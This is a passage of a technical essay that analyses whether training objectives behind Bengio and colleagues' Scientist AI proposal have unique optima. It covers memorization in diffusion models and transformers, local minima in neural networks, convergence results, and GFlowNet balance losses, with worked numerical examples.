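This bound applies to the population. On a finite dataset, only the training images could have produced the noisy image. Suppose each image is a single pixel, the training set contains two images with values −1 and 1, and the network receives a noisy value of 0.3. With noise of size 0.5, Bayes' rule gives the image with value 1 a probability of 0.917, so the best estimate is 0.917 − 0.083 = 0.83. With noise of size 0.2, the best estimate is less than a millionth below 1. If real pixel values were spread evenly between −2 and 2, the correct estimate would be about 0.3 in both cases.

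Generation with the exact minimizer therefore ends at a training image. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, describe a feedback loop in which, as the partly denoised image gets closer to one training image, the posterior probability of that training image rises and the next step pulls more strongly towards it. They conclude that any originality in a diffusion model's output must come from the model's failure to achieve its training objective.

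Noise can turn any training image into any input, so the loss determines the network's output everywhere, and gaps in coverage cannot explain this result. The unique optimum is exactly Bayesian for a prior that gives each of the n training images probability 1/n and every other image probability zero. The error is in this prior, which comes from the choice to average over the dataset.

### Why trained diffusion models often do not copy

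Real diffusion models sometimes copy their training data. *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that Stable Diffusion and DALL·E can reproduce a non-negligible part of theirs. But most of what diffusion models generate is new, and three sets of experiments help to explain why.

Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained pairs of networks on non-overlapping sets of face photographs and had both networks in each pair generate images from the same initial noise. With up to 100 training images each, the networks reproduced their own training images. With 1,000, the output resembled training images but was distorted in places. With 100,000, the two networks produced nearly identical faces that no longer resembled images in either training set. The exact minimizers for the two sets would have produced different images, so neither network can have been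 close to its minimizer.

Two networks that agree could share an error, so Kadkhodaie and colleagues also tested networks on artificial images for which they knew the best denoiser. The networks were nearly optimal on images made of smooth regions separated by smooth contours. On another kind of image, they retained wave-like patterns that an optimal denoiser would remove. The networks seem to have a built-in bias toward such patterns, and this bias happens to suit photographs. *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025) finds further evidence of the bias in convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, but reports that transformers do not appear to have it.

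Kamb and Ganguli derived what a convolutional network would do if it minimized the empirical risk as well as its design permits. They considered two restrictions. The first is that shifting the input image shifts the output by the same amount. With this restriction alone, the network can only produce shifted copies of training images. The second is that each pixel's output depends only on a small patch of the input around it. Each patch then has its own posterior over training images. The posteriors of distant patches can concentrate on different images, so the result is a mosaic of pieces from many images. With both restrictions, a piece can also appear in a different position than in its training image.

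The resulting formula requires no training, only a choice of patch size for each stage of generation. From the same initial noise, it predicted the images of trained convolutional networks with a median r² (the share of variation that a prediction accounts for) of 0.94 to 0.96 on four standard datasets. For networks that also have attention layers, which connect distant parts of an image, the median fell to about 0.77 on the only dataset for which it was reported. The formula also offers an explanation for extra limbs in generated pictures, since the patches used late in generation are too small to show how many limbs a figure already has. *Information Spreading in Diffusion Models from Effective Field Theory* (2026) builds on this account and also describes its image-by-image agreement with trained models as close.

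The training loss still has a single minimizer among the functions that obey the restrictions, and the trained networks come close to it. But this minimizer depends as much on the restrictions, which are a design decision, as on the objective.

Locality cannot be the whole explanation, because similar networks do memorize if they are trained long enough. Bonnaire and colleagues trained networks with 4 million weights on between 128 and 32,768 small greyscale images of faces. They counted a generated image as memorized if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. Image quality levelled off after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the dataset. Memorization began later, after roughly 300 steps per training image, or about 300,000 steps for 1,000 images. The onset of memorization was still proportional to the number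 of images when every step used the entire dataset, so the delay was not simply due to the network seeing each image less often in a larger dataset.

Their explanation is that the exact minimizer for a finite dataset has a smooth part, which is close to the correct function, and a jagged part, which is specific to the dataset. Networks learn smooth functions faster, so for a period the network has learned the smooth part and little else. Stopping training during this period produces a good model. The time needed to learn each part was inversely proportional to the network's width. The experiments used networks of 1 to 16 million weights, which are small by current standards, so the exact figures may not hold for larger ones.

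### Regression tasks in a transformer's input

A network can also memorize when its training data look unlimited. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on linear regression in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. Each task is a hidden list of eight coefficients, w. The transformer sees up to 16 examples, each with eight random inputs x and an output y equal to w·x plus noise of variance 0.25. It predicts each output from the examples before it. Its weights stay fixed during a task, so it has to infer the task from its input, which is called in-context learning.

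Raventós and colleagues drew M tasks from a normal distribution and generated every training sequence from one of them, with new inputs and new noise. In the standard run, the transformer trained on 128 million different sequences, but they all came from the same M tasks.

The loss is again the squared error, and its unique minimizer is the Bayesian estimate under a prior that gives each of the M tasks equal probability. For a new task from the normal distribution, the best estimate is instead ridge regression, which is the Bayesian estimate when the prior is that normal distribution. Suppose there is only one coefficient, the training tasks are 0.5 and −1, and the new task is 2. After one example with x = 1 and y = 2, the minimizer of the training loss gives 0.50 and ridge regression gives 2/1.25 = 1.6. After ten such examples, ridge regression gives 20/10.25 = 1.95, while the other estimate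 is still 0.50 because its prior allows only 0.5 and −1.

With up to about 64 tasks, the transformers behaved like the exact minimizer and did poorly on new tasks. With more tasks, they began to depart from it. Their loss on the training tasks was higher than it could have been, but they did much better on new tasks than the exact minimizer would have. When the number of tasks was below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768, training on more sequences per task brought the transformer closer to the minimizer of its training loss. Above that threshold, it brought the transformer closer to ridge regression, even though every sequence still came from the same finite list of tasks.

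Raventós and colleagues tested whether the transformers failed to memorize so many tasks because they had not trained long enough. They trained a smaller transformer for four times as long, and its threshold stayed between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. They take this as evidence that the transition is more than underfitting, while acknowledging that any training run is finite. In small transformers, greater width or depth raised the threshold, so larger networks needed more tasks before they stopped memorizing.

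Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, repeated the comparison on regression, a classification problem and guessing the contents of an urn from a few draws. They point out that both behaviours are Bayesian and differ only in the prior. In their model, the transformer's forecast is a weighted average of the two Bayesian forecasts, and the weights depend on how well each fits the training data and how complex it is to implement. With three adjustable constants, the model predicted the transformers' outputs almost perfectly throughout training.

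For intermediate numbers of tasks, the transformer also generalized early in training and memorized later. The time until this switch grew faster than linearly with the number of tasks. With enough tasks, the switch could come long after any practical training run ends, so it is hard to tell a true threshold from a very slow transition.

In both the diffusion and regression experiments, the networks do well on new cases because they have not reached the unique optimum of their training loss. Their answers fit a prior that nobody specified, which differs from the one the objective implies and is determined by architecture, training time and the number of tasks. This also limits the claim that more computing power makes a system safer by bringing it closer to the optimum, because on a fixed dataset that optimum can merely repeat the data.

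### What unlimited synthetic data covers

Bengio and colleagues address this problem for one half of the Scientist AI, the inference machine, which can train on unlimited synthetic examples from the world model. If every example is new, the training loss estimates a population risk, and memorizing past examples does not lower it. Experiments support this for regression. Raventós and colleagues cite earlier work in which transformers given a new task with every sequence learned ridge regression, the exact minimizer in that case.

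The regression experiments also show that the designers have to draw new theories as well as new examples. If the world model produced endless examples from a fixed list of 1,000 theories, the exact minimizer would average over those theories and assign zero probability to all others. The proposed world model is a neural network that generates theories, so drawing new ones is feasible in principle. Bengio and colleagues also allow for real data in the inference machine's training, for instance through text completion. That part of the loss would be an empirical risk, with the problems described above.

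The world model has to learn from a finite set of observations. Bengio and colleagues want to train it to match the Bayesian posterior over theories, where the observations are the evidence and the prior penalizes length. The usual method, maximum likelihood, minimizes the empirical risk instead. Targeting the posterior gives some protection against memorization. Suppose the data are 1,000 flips of the 0.8 coin, 800 of them heads. A theory that lists every flip predicts the data perfectly but takes about 1,000 bits to state, so its prior weight is about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. The theory that heads has probability 0.8 is short and gives the data a probability of about 2⁻⁷²². Its posterior weight is therefore larger by a factor of about 2²⁷⁸, less the few bits needed to state it. A compressed list would close most of this gap, so the degree of protection depends on the language in which the theories are written.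 Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers have so far tried these methods only on theories short enough for a fairly small network to generate.

Even an exact posterior can be far from the truth when there is little data. The 0.2 coin shows three heads in a row with probability 0.008. When it does, the posterior gives the 0.8 coin a probability of 0.985, and the forecast for the next flip is 0.79 although the true probability is 0.2. That forecast is the correct inference from three flips, and it uniquely minimizes the simulated objective.

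In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio and colleagues distinguish the posterior from the true distribution and define safety relative to the posterior. They write that more computation brings the predictor closer to the posterior, but that their theorems do not settle whether the finite dataset contains enough information for the posterior to reflect the relevant hazards. In the coin example, moving the forecast from 0.79 towards 0.2 would require more flips, and more computation would not help.

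## A convex loss and a non-convex network

With unlimited simulated data, training has the right loss to minimize, but it still has to find the minimum. The standard procedure, gradient descent, computes the slope of the loss at the current weights and takes a small step downhill. It can get stuck wherever the slope is zero, and a loss with a single global minimum can have many such places. The log loss would have no false minima if the optimizer could adjust the reported probabilities directly, but they can appear because it has to adjust the network's weights instead.

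### Convexity in the reported distribution

A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never dips below the graph, and strictly convex if the line stays above the graph everywhere between them. The function −ln t is strictly convex for positive t because its second derivative, 1/t², is positive. We take two reports, q₀ and q₁, and mix them in proportions 1 − λ and λ, with λ between 0 and 1. For each outcome y,

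−ln[(1 − λ)q₀(y) + λq₁(y)] ≤ −(1 − λ) ln q₀(y) − λ ln q₁(y)

Multiplying by p(y) and summing over the outcomes gives the same inequality for the expected log loss L:

L((1 − λ)q₀ + λq₁) ≤ (1 − λ)L(q₀) + λL(q₁)

If both losses are finite, the inequality is strict whenever the two reports differ on an outcome that can occur. For the machine that jams with probability 0.7, the reports 0.5 and 0.9 have losses of 0.693 and 0.765 nats, which average 0.729. The report halfway between them, 0.7, has a loss of 0.611.

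Let q₁ be the truth p, and let q₀ be any worse report. The right side is then below L(q₀) for every positive λ. A small step towards the truth therefore lowers the loss, so no wrong report can be a local minimum. Convexity alone would allow many equally good reports. Strict convexity rules that out, because a mixture of two different best reports would be better than both. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) uses a series expansion around q = p, which proves only that the truth is a local minimum, and convexity then implies that it is the global minimum.

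The same holds for a forecaster with many inputs, whose expected loss is a weighted average of such functions, one per input. An optimizer that could adjust each answer freely would reach the posterior from any starting point.

### A network with two weights

Consider a network with two weights, a and b, and no input. It multiplies the weights to get a logit (the logarithm of the odds) and reports q = 1/(1 + e^(−ab)). If the true probability is 0.7, the expected loss is

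L(a, b) = ln(1 + e^(ab)) − 0.7ab

To report 0.7, the network needs a logit of ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.847. The loss is still strictly convex in the logit, but it is not convex in a and b. The pairs (1, 0.847) and (−1, −0.847) both attain the minimum loss of 0.611, while their midpoint, (0, 0), gives a report of 0.5 and a loss of 0.693. A convex function cannot be higher at the midpoint than at both ends.

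The slopes of the loss are

∂L/∂a = (q − 0.7)b and ∂L/∂b = (q − 0.7)a

At (0, 0) both partial derivatives are zero, so gradient descent that starts there never moves, although the report is wrong by 0.2. The point is a saddle rather than a local minimum, because the loss falls in some directions, to 0.691 at (0.1, 0.1), and rises in others, to 0.695 at (0.1, −0.1). With small steps, gradient descent goes from (0.1, 0.1) to (0.92, 0.92) and from (−0.1, −0.1) to (−0.92, −0.92). It converges to the saddle only from starting points with b = −a, and a random start has probability zero of being on that line.

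*Global Stability and Loss Convergence in Matrix Factorization* (2026) studies the same structure with matrices in place of a and b. Two kinds of change to the product matrix do not affect the log loss on the training inputs. The first adds the same amount to the logits of all possible answers to a question, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. The second changes how the matrix acts on inputs that are not weighted sums of the training inputs, which may change the answers to new questions. If the loss attains its minimum, the best product matrix is unique apart from these two kinds of change.

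### Symmetries, bad minima and limited expressiveness

The networks with weights (0.92, 0.92) and (−0.92, −0.92) differ only in their weights, as do networks with swapped units. Both output 0.7, so a training run that ends at either has succeeded.

Limited expressiveness can prevent a network from reporting the true probability. Suppose we force b to equal a. The logit is then a², which is never negative, so the network cannot report less than 0.5. If the true probability is 0.3, its best report is 0.5, with a loss of 0.693 instead of 0.611. More training cannot correct this error, because 0.5 is the unique optimum among the reports available to the network. *Neural Architectures for Amortized Bayesian Inference* (2026) notes the same problem with single-peaked approximations to posteriors that occupy several separate regions.

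A bad local minimum is a different obstacle. The network could express the right answer, but no small change to its current weights lowers the loss. Training again from new initial weights might succeed where more training from the same point would not. The two obstacles are hard to tell apart from the final loss alone. For example, either could explain why the multilayer perceptrons failed the pairing task.

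### Networks with provably bad minima

Even a single neuron can have bad local minima. In *Exponentially many local minima for single neurons* (1996), Auer, Herbster and Warmuth considered a neuron that multiplies its input x by a weight w and outputs 1/(1 + e^(−wx)). One example has two training pairs, an input of 10 with target 0.55 and an input of 0.7 with target 0.25. Under squared error, the best weight is about 0.013, with a total error of 0.064. Another local minimum is at w = −1.57, with an error of 0.30, and the error rises to about 0.32 between the two.

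At w = −1.57, the neuron matches the 0.25 target exactly but outputs almost zero where the target is 0.55. Its output curve is so flat there that a small change in w barely affects the error. The slope of the log loss at the same point, however, is −5.5, so training moves w back up towards that loss's only minimum, which is again near 0.013. Auer and colleagues show that the log loss of such a neuron is always convex in the weights.

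For a single neuron trained with squared error, n training examples in d dimensions can be constructed to produce ⌊n/d⌋ᵈ local minima, so ten two-dimensional examples can produce 25. The construction requires a bounded loss and examples that no weights fit exactly. If some weights fit all the examples, the neuron has no bad minima under mild conditions.

When the target is a probability, the expected Brier score is the squared error plus a term the forecaster cannot control. The Brier score and the log loss are both strictly proper, but a single neuron can have exponentially many suboptimal local minima under the Brier score and has none under the log loss. Strict propriety therefore does not determine whether gradient descent reaches the optimum. The log loss does not keep its advantage in larger networks, since even the two-weight model is non-convex.

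Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, studied networks that add up the outputs of k units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the inputs and replaces it with zero if it is negative. The correct answers come from a fixed target network whose k weight vectors have length one and are at right angles to each other. A learner of the same form minimizes the expected squared error over normally distributed inputs, so it is not limited by a shortage of data. Exactly one function has zero error, and the learner can express it.

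They nevertheless proved that bad local minima exist for every k from 6 to 20. They first ran gradient descent until it stopped at a point where the slope was nearly zero and the error was clearly positive. They then verified by computer, without rounding errors, that the loss curves upward in every direction there and that this curvature changes slowly enough to guarantee a true local minimum very close by. For k = 6, five of the learner's units each nearly match one target unit and also fit part of the remaining target unit, while the sixth points partly away from it.

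Safran and Shamir ran gradient descent from 1,000 random starts for each combination of sizes to find out how often training ends in bad minima. The table gives the share of runs that ended in a verified bad minimum.

| Units in target network | Learner has the same number | One extra unit | Two extra units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12.6% | 0.1% | none |
| 12 | 58.5% | 0.3% | none |
| 15 | 80.3% | 10.1% | none |
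| 18 | 90% | 36.9% | none |

A few spare units helped greatly, and Safran and Shamir conjectured that with enough of them one might prove that no bad minima remain. *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections* (2026) rules this out in a related setting. For units with two-dimensional weight vectors and positive output weights, it proves that some target leaves a bad local minimum at every learner width of three or more. As its title indicates, the remedy is to add skip connections, which let information bypass a layer. The proof doesn't show how often training ends in a bad minimum, and the table suggests that such minima can become rare well before they disappear.

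### Very wide networks

Safran and Shamir cite several results showing that a network large enough relative to its dataset has no bad local minima. These results concern the average loss over a finite dataset, and the exact minimizer of that loss may just repeat the data. For the posterior, we need a result about the expected loss.

The two-weight model shows how width can help. If training follows the slope continuously, the logit z = ab changes at the rate

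dz/dt = (a² + b²)(0.7 − q)

The factor 0.7 − q always has the right sign, so the logit moves towards 0.847 unless a² + b² is zero, as it is at the saddle. The factor a² + b² is the simplest case of the neural tangent kernel, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced in 2018. The kernel measures how strongly a training step on one input moves the outputs on that input and on others.

Now let the logit be the sum of m products aⱼbⱼ, divided by √m. We start with every aⱼ at zero and draw every bⱼ from a standard normal distribution. The kernel is then the average of aⱼ² + bⱼ², which starts close to 1 when m is large. By the end of training, each aⱼ is about 0.847bⱼ/√m, which is less than 1% of bⱼ when m = 10,000. The kernel therefore hardly changes, and the logit moves almost as if the optimizer could adjust it directly. The loss is still non-convex in the weights, but training stays away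 from the points where it could get stuck.

### Convergence for posterior estimation

McNamara, Loper and Regier (2025), in *Globally Convergent Variational Inference*, applied this idea to networks that learn a posterior from simulated pairs of parameter and data. They assume that the network reports a distribution from an exponential family, such as the normal distributions. The log loss of such a report is

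−ln q(θ) = A(η) − η·T(θ) − ln h(θ)

where η holds the numbers that the network outputs, T(θ) is a fixed list of functions of the parameter, h(θ) is a fixed weight, and A(η) makes the probabilities add up to one. Only A(η) is curved in η. Its second derivative is the variance of T(θ), which is positive if the family has no redundant coordinates. The expected loss is therefore strictly convex in the function that the network computes, and at most one function minimizes it, apart from differences on inputs of probability zero.

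They then show that gradient descent gets as close as desired to the minimum loss if the network is wide enough and trains for long enough. In the limit of infinite width, the excess loss after training time t is at most a constant divided by t, so reducing this bound tenfold takes ten times as long. The constant depends on how far the initial function is from the best one.

The theorem covers a network with one hidden layer, a specific random initialization and continuous-time training on the exact expected loss. It requires that the inputs lie in a bounded region, that the tangent kernel is positive definite (so any error in the outputs produces a nonzero gradient) and that a best function exists among those the kernel can represent. It does not give a network width sufficient for a given error. The limit is the best member of the chosen family, which may not be the exact posterior.

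McNamara and colleagues tested whether the result holds outside these conditions. In a small problem about inferring an angle, they compared networks of 64, 256 and 1,024 units with simplified versions whose outputs are exactly linear in the weights. The difference between each network and its simplified version shrank as width increased, and at 1,024 units the two were nearly identical. In another experiment, a network of a different design had to locate five cluster centres and list them in the right order. It got the order right in all 100 runs when trained on simulated pairs, but in two or three of 100 when trained on the evidence lower bound (ELBO), the most common objective for approximating posteriors.

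Maximizing the ELBO is equivalent to minimizing KL(q‖p), the KL divergence with its arguments swapped. This divergence is also zero only at the exact posterior, so if the network can express that posterior, both objectives have the same unique optimum. But the ELBO evaluates a report only at parameter values drawn from that report. If the report is concentrated on a wrong ordering of the clusters, samples from it rarely or never include the right one.

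A further experiment isolated the effect of the objective. Two runs used the same network, data and learning rate to infer how far 50 images of handwritten digits had been rotated. The network trained on simulated pairs came closer to the posterior on every measure, including KL(q‖p). Since the ELBO objective minimizes KL(q‖p), the network trained with it had not found its optimum.

Other theorems about trained posteriors assume this step. *AIM* (2026), which develops amortized inference for models of transitions between states, proves that the network's posterior concentrates on the true parameter as data accumulate. One premise is that the KL divergence from the exact posterior to the network's output goes to zero as the number of simulations grows. A statistician who uses the theorem therefore needs other grounds to believe that training succeeded.

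### Uniqueness as evidence about training

A unique optimum is, by itself, weak evidence about what training finds. The Brier score and the log loss share an optimum on a single neuron, and the ELBO and the simulated-pairs objective can share one on a posterior. In each pair, though, training can get stuck with one objective where it does not with the other. Convexity in the network's outputs is better evidence, particularly when the network has far more units than the task needs. The results of McNamara and colleagues, together with the small transformers that came close to exact posteriors, make it reasonable to expect good convergence on simple simulated problems. No theorem here shows the same for a large network that reasons about the whole world.

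Bengio and colleagues go further and write that a larger inference network will always perform better, because synthetic data never run out. The experiments of Safran and Shamir support a weaker claim. Giving the learner more units than the target made bad minima rarer, but training failed more often when the two networks grew together. Bengio and colleagues also warn that a network learning a distribution over theories can miss a whole group of good theories if it never tries any of them, and that only trying every theory would guarantee finding them all.

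This weakens the claim that the system has no freedom in its outputs. Where bad minima exist, the random starting weights help determine the trained network's answers. Some of these failures are detectable because the optimum is unique. If two networks train on the same strictly proper expected loss and still disagree on questions that training covers, at least one of them has missed the optimum. Agreement is weaker evidence that both have reached it, because networks can fail in the same way. Of Safran and Shamir's 1,000 runs with six units, three got trapped, and all three found essentially the same wrong solution, with the units in a different order.

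## GFlowNets: what the balance conditions fix and what they leave free

The log loss on simulated pairs works when a network can assign a probability to every hypothesis. Causal graphs and scientific theories are too numerous for that. A GFlowNet (generative flow network) instead builds one hypothesis at a time from small pieces, and training adjusts how often it produces each one. Emmanuel Bengio, Yoshua Bengio and three colleagues introduced the method in 2021, and it is the main training method in the Scientist AI proposal. Its losses determine how often each finished hypothesis appears, but usually not the steps used to build it.

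### Flows, policies and scores

A GFlowNet starts from an empty object and adds a piece at each step until the object is finished. The partly built objects are its states, and the possible steps between them form a directed graph. Every finished object x has a positive reward R(x). The aim is to produce x with probability R(x)/Z, where Z is the sum of the rewards of all finished objects.

In a small example, the start leads to state a or state b. State a leads only to x, while b leads to x or y. The score is 3 for x and 1 for y, so Z = 4 and the network should produce x with probability 0.75.

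Suppose four units of flow leave the start, and three must arrive at x and one at y. If x receives 1.5 units from each of a and b, then 1.5 units pass through a and 2.5 through b, because b also supplies y. The forward policy P_F(s′|s) is the share of the flow leaving s that goes to s′. The probability of moving from the start to a is therefore 1.5/4 = 0.375, and the probability of moving from b to x is 1.5/2.5 = 0.6. The backward policy P_B(s|s′) is the share of the flow arriving at s′ that came from s, so at x it is one half for both a and b. The backward policy is used for training and isn't needed to generate an object.

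### Three balance conditions and their losses

*Trajectory balance* (2022) compares three ways to train a GFlowNet. Each loss is the squared logarithm of a ratio that equals one when the flows balance.

In flow matching, the network estimates the flow along every step, and training penalizes any state where inflow and outflow differ:

loss(s) = [ln (flow into s / flow out of s)]²

At a finished object, the score takes the place of the outflow.

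Detailed balance looks at a single step from s to s′. The network estimates a flow F(s) for each state and both policies, and the condition is

F(s) P_F(s′|s) = F(s′) P_B(s|s′)

with F(x) = R(x) at finished objects. The loss is the squared logarithm of the left side divided by the right. *GFlowNet Foundations* (2021) derives flow matching from this condition by adding up the equations for all steps into s′, since the backward probabilities add up to one.

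Trajectory balance covers a whole path τ from the start to a finished object x. If we multiply the detailed-balance equations along the path, the flows of the intermediate states cancel, which leaves

Z P_F(τ) = R(x) P_B(τ|x)

Here P_F(τ) is the product of the forward probabilities along the path, and P_B(τ|x) is the product of the backward ones. The network learns Z as one more adjustable number, and its loss is

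loss(τ) = [ln (Z P_F(τ) / (R(x) P_B(τ|x)))]²

On the path through b to x, the left side of the balance equation is 4 × 0.625 × 0.6 = 1.5 and the right side is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. A network that picked b with probability 0.7 would have 1.68 on the left and a loss of (ln 1.12)² = 0.013 on this path.

Under the first two losses, a surprising score at the end of a long path affects the early steps only after training has corrected the states in between, one by one. Trajectory balance adjusts every step at once. Whitammer and colleagues found that it usually trained faster, although it can make individual updates noisier.

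### Why zero loss gives the right probabilities

Suppose the trajectory-balance loss is zero on every path. For a given object x, we add up the balance equations of all paths that end there:

Z Σ P_F(τ) = R(x) Σ P_B(τ|x)

The sum on the left is the probability P(x) that the network produces x. The sum on the right is one. If we begin at x and step backwards at random according to the backward policy, we must arrive at the start, because the graph has no cycles and only the start has no predecessor. The probabilities of the possible backward walks therefore add up to one, and

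Z P(x) = R(x)

Adding up Z P(x) = R(x) over all finished objects gives Z = Σ R(x), since the probabilities P(x) add up to one. So P(x) = R(x)/Z, as required.

A GFlowNet's loss is exactly zero when the flows balance perfectly, so unlike the log loss, it directly measures how well the flows balance on the paths checked.

### Prior times likelihood as the score

To obtain a posterior, we let the objects be hypotheses h and set

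R(h) = P(h) P(D|h)

where P(h) is the prior and P(D|h) the likelihood of the data D. The sum of these scores is P(D), so R(h)/Z is the posterior P(h|D) by Bayes' rule. For the machine that jammed on Monday, the scores of the two theories were 0.48 and 0.16. Their ratio is 3 to 1, the same as for x and y, and a GFlowNet with these scores would produce theory A with probability 0.75.

Each training step needs the score of only the hypothesis at the end of the sampled path, not a sum over all hypotheses. However, calculating that score requires a likelihood that can be evaluated, which training on simulated pairs does not. The score must also be exactly prior times likelihood. Experimenters often raise it to a power to favour high-scoring objects, which changes the target.

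### Different routes to the same endpoints

The proof uses only one fact about the backward policy, which is that its probabilities add up to one. Other backward policies therefore lead to the same endpoints:

| Share of x's flow that comes through a | 50% | 99% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward probability of a at the start | 0.375 | 0.7425 | 0.75 |
| Forward probability of x from b | 0.6 | 0.029 | 0 |
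| Probability of producing x | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

All three networks satisfy every balance equation. The last is a limiting case, because both sides of the equation for the path through b to x are zero and the logarithm of their ratio is undefined. *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets the designer choose any backward policy whose probabilities are all positive. With such a policy, we can get as close to the last column as we like while keeping the loss at zero.

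Once the backward policy is fixed, exactly one forward policy balances it. To calculate that forward policy, we start from the scores and use the backward policy to divide each state's flow among its predecessors, back to the start. The forward probabilities are ratios of the resulting flows. If the network learns both policies together, the loss has infinitely many minimizers, which have the same endpoint distribution but give different probabilities to the paths. *Evaluating GFlowNet from partial episodes for stable and flexible policy-based training* (2026) likewise states that any backward policy can define the target distribution over paths.

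Bengio and colleagues claim that only one solution gives a GFlowNet zero loss. This is true of the probabilities of finished objects, but it is true of the probabilities of routes only if the backward policy is fixed or each state in the graph has a single predecessor. When each state has a single predecessor, only one backward policy is possible, and training is equivalent to entropy-regularized reinforcement learning.

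Whitammer and colleagues studied the effect of this freedom by training GFlowNets on grids where each step either moves one square along one axis or ends the route. A 64-by-64 grid has about 6 × 10³⁶ routes to the far corner. Networks that learned both policies tended to take all their steps in one direction before taking any in the other, while networks with a fixed uniform backward policy had to spread their routes out. Both kinds reached the same low error in the endpoint distribution, but those that learned both policies reached it much faster on the large grid. The researchers suggest that the one-direction-first pattern is easier for a network to represent precisely because the same two probabilities apply across much of the grid. The choice among equally good optima was therefore systematic and probably came from the network's design.

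A designer can also choose the distribution over the paths to each object. *Towards Understanding and Improving GFlowNet Training* (2023) introduces a guide, which is a preferred distribution of this kind. The method first trains the backward policy to follow the guide, then freezes it and trains the forward policy, which now has a unique optimum. The paper's proposed guide sends as much flow as possible through pieces that many high-scoring objects share.

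### Paths that training never tries

The proof assumed zero loss on every path, but training measures the loss only on the paths it samples. *Rethinking GFlowNet Training* (2026) points out that a balance condition needs a distribution over paths to become a training objective. The objective has the same exact minimizers under any distribution that gives every path a positive probability, but this no longer holds if the distribution leaves out a path.

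Suppose that training on our small graph never samples the path to y, and that the backward policy sends half of x's flow through a. The two paths to x then give two equations in three unknowns, Z and the two forward probabilities. These equations have a solution for every Z ≥ 3, with P(x) = 3/Z. A network with Z = 3 always produces x, and one with Z = 6 produces x half the time, yet both have zero loss on both paths to x.

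GFlowNets often train on paths sampled from their own forward policy, which makes this problem worse. A softmax, the usual way for a network to output probabilities, never gives exactly zero, so training will eventually sample the path to y. But suppose the paths to x are in balance and the network produces y once in a thousand samples, when the right frequency is one in four. The average loss over its own samples is 0.034. If it produces y only once in a million samples, the distribution is worse, but the average loss falls by a factor of about 200, to 0.00016, because the one path with a large mismatch is almost never sampled.

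Hu and colleagues prove a bound that makes the role of coverage explicit. Let M be the average of the squared log ratio over the training paths. For trajectory balance, the KL divergences between the network's endpoint distribution and the target, added up in both directions, satisfy

KL(P‖R/Z) + KL(R/Z‖P) ≤ c √(C M)

Here c is the total absolute difference between the network's path probabilities and those of the target flow, and it is at most 2. The coverage ratio C is the largest value, over all paths, of a path's share of that difference divided by its share of the training samples. For the network that produces y once in a million samples, C is 500,000, and the bound is 4.5 nats, compared with an actual value of 3.2. If training never samples a path on which the two flows differ, C is infinite and the bound is uninformative. Even with good coverage, the loss has to fall by a factor of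 100 to lower the bound by a factor of ten, because the bound is proportional to the square root of the loss.

The usual remedy is to explore, either by training on a more random version of the forward policy or by replacing a small fraction of steps with random ones. *Avoid What You Know* (2026) gives an example, with a target made of rings, where occasional random steps still draw too many samples from a region the network already fits well, causing it to misrepresent other high-probability regions. Departing from the network's own policy also has drawbacks. Lazar Atanackovic and Emmanuel Bengio (2024), in *Investigating Generalization Behaviours of Generative Flow Networks*, found that GFlowNets are sensitive to training on paths from other sources. This sensitivity comes from imperfect training, since the exact optimum does not depend on the source as long as the source covers everything.

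In the Scientist AI, the objects would be theories, and an unsampled path could lead to the only theory that predicts a particular harm. The loss would not reveal that this theory was missing. Bengio and colleagues warn about missing a whole group of good theories in this way.

### Graphs with cycles

If steps can be undone, a path may loop, and the argument that a backward walk must reach the start no longer works as stated. Morozov, Maksimov and colleagues (2025) prove in *Revisiting Non-Acyclic GFlowNets in Discrete Environments* that each positive backward policy still has exactly one matching forward policy. In a finite graph, a backward walk with positive probabilities may loop for a while, but it reaches the start with probability one.

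If the graph has cycles, the balance conditions also leave the average path length free. Adding the same amount of flow to every step of a cycle raises the inflow and outflow of each state on it equally. The balance conditions still hold and the endpoints keep their probabilities, but the network takes more steps on average before it finishes. Hu and colleagues exclude cycles and also assume a finite average path length.

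### Tests against known targets

Whether trained GFlowNets reach their target is an empirical question. *Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks* (Deleu, Góis and colleagues, 2022) describes an early test on a posterior. The hypotheses were graphs of arrows between variables, without cycles. The network added one arrow at a time, so it could build a graph with k arrows in k! different orders. With five variables there are 29,281 such graphs, few enough to score them all and calculate the exact posterior. For each of 20 randomly generated true graphs, the researchers drew 100 observations, trained a GFlowNet, and compared its probabilities for individual arrows and longer connections with the exact ones. They report that the two sets of probabilities were strongly correlated.

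Correlation is a weak test, because well-correlated probabilities can still be systematically too high or too low. Deleu and colleagues also tested the methods on a harder problem, using 5,400 measurements of proteins in immune cells, some taken after experimenters had perturbed the cells. They measured how reliably each method gave arrows in a reference graph a higher probability than other arrows, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. The exact posterior scored 0.816, the GFlowNet 0.700, and a standard sampling method 0.665. The reference graph may contain mistakes, so these scores measure the distance to the posterior only indirectly, but they suggest that the GFlowNet had not reached it.

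*When Do GFlowNets Learn the Right Distribution?* (da Silva, Alves and colleagues, 2025) shows that the harm from a violation of balance depends on where it occurs. In the small graph, 0.4 units of surplus flow that end up at x raise its probability from 0.75 to 0.773. The same surplus at y raises that object's probability from 0.25 to 0.318, an error three times as large. In a regular tree with equal scores, an error near the start can do more harm than one near the end, because more objects are reachable from it. The paper then divides each step's term in the loss by the number of finished objects still reachable from it, which keeps early steps from dominating the loss without changing the exact optimum. Training converged faster on the two of four tasks where early steps had dominated, and about as fast as before on the others.

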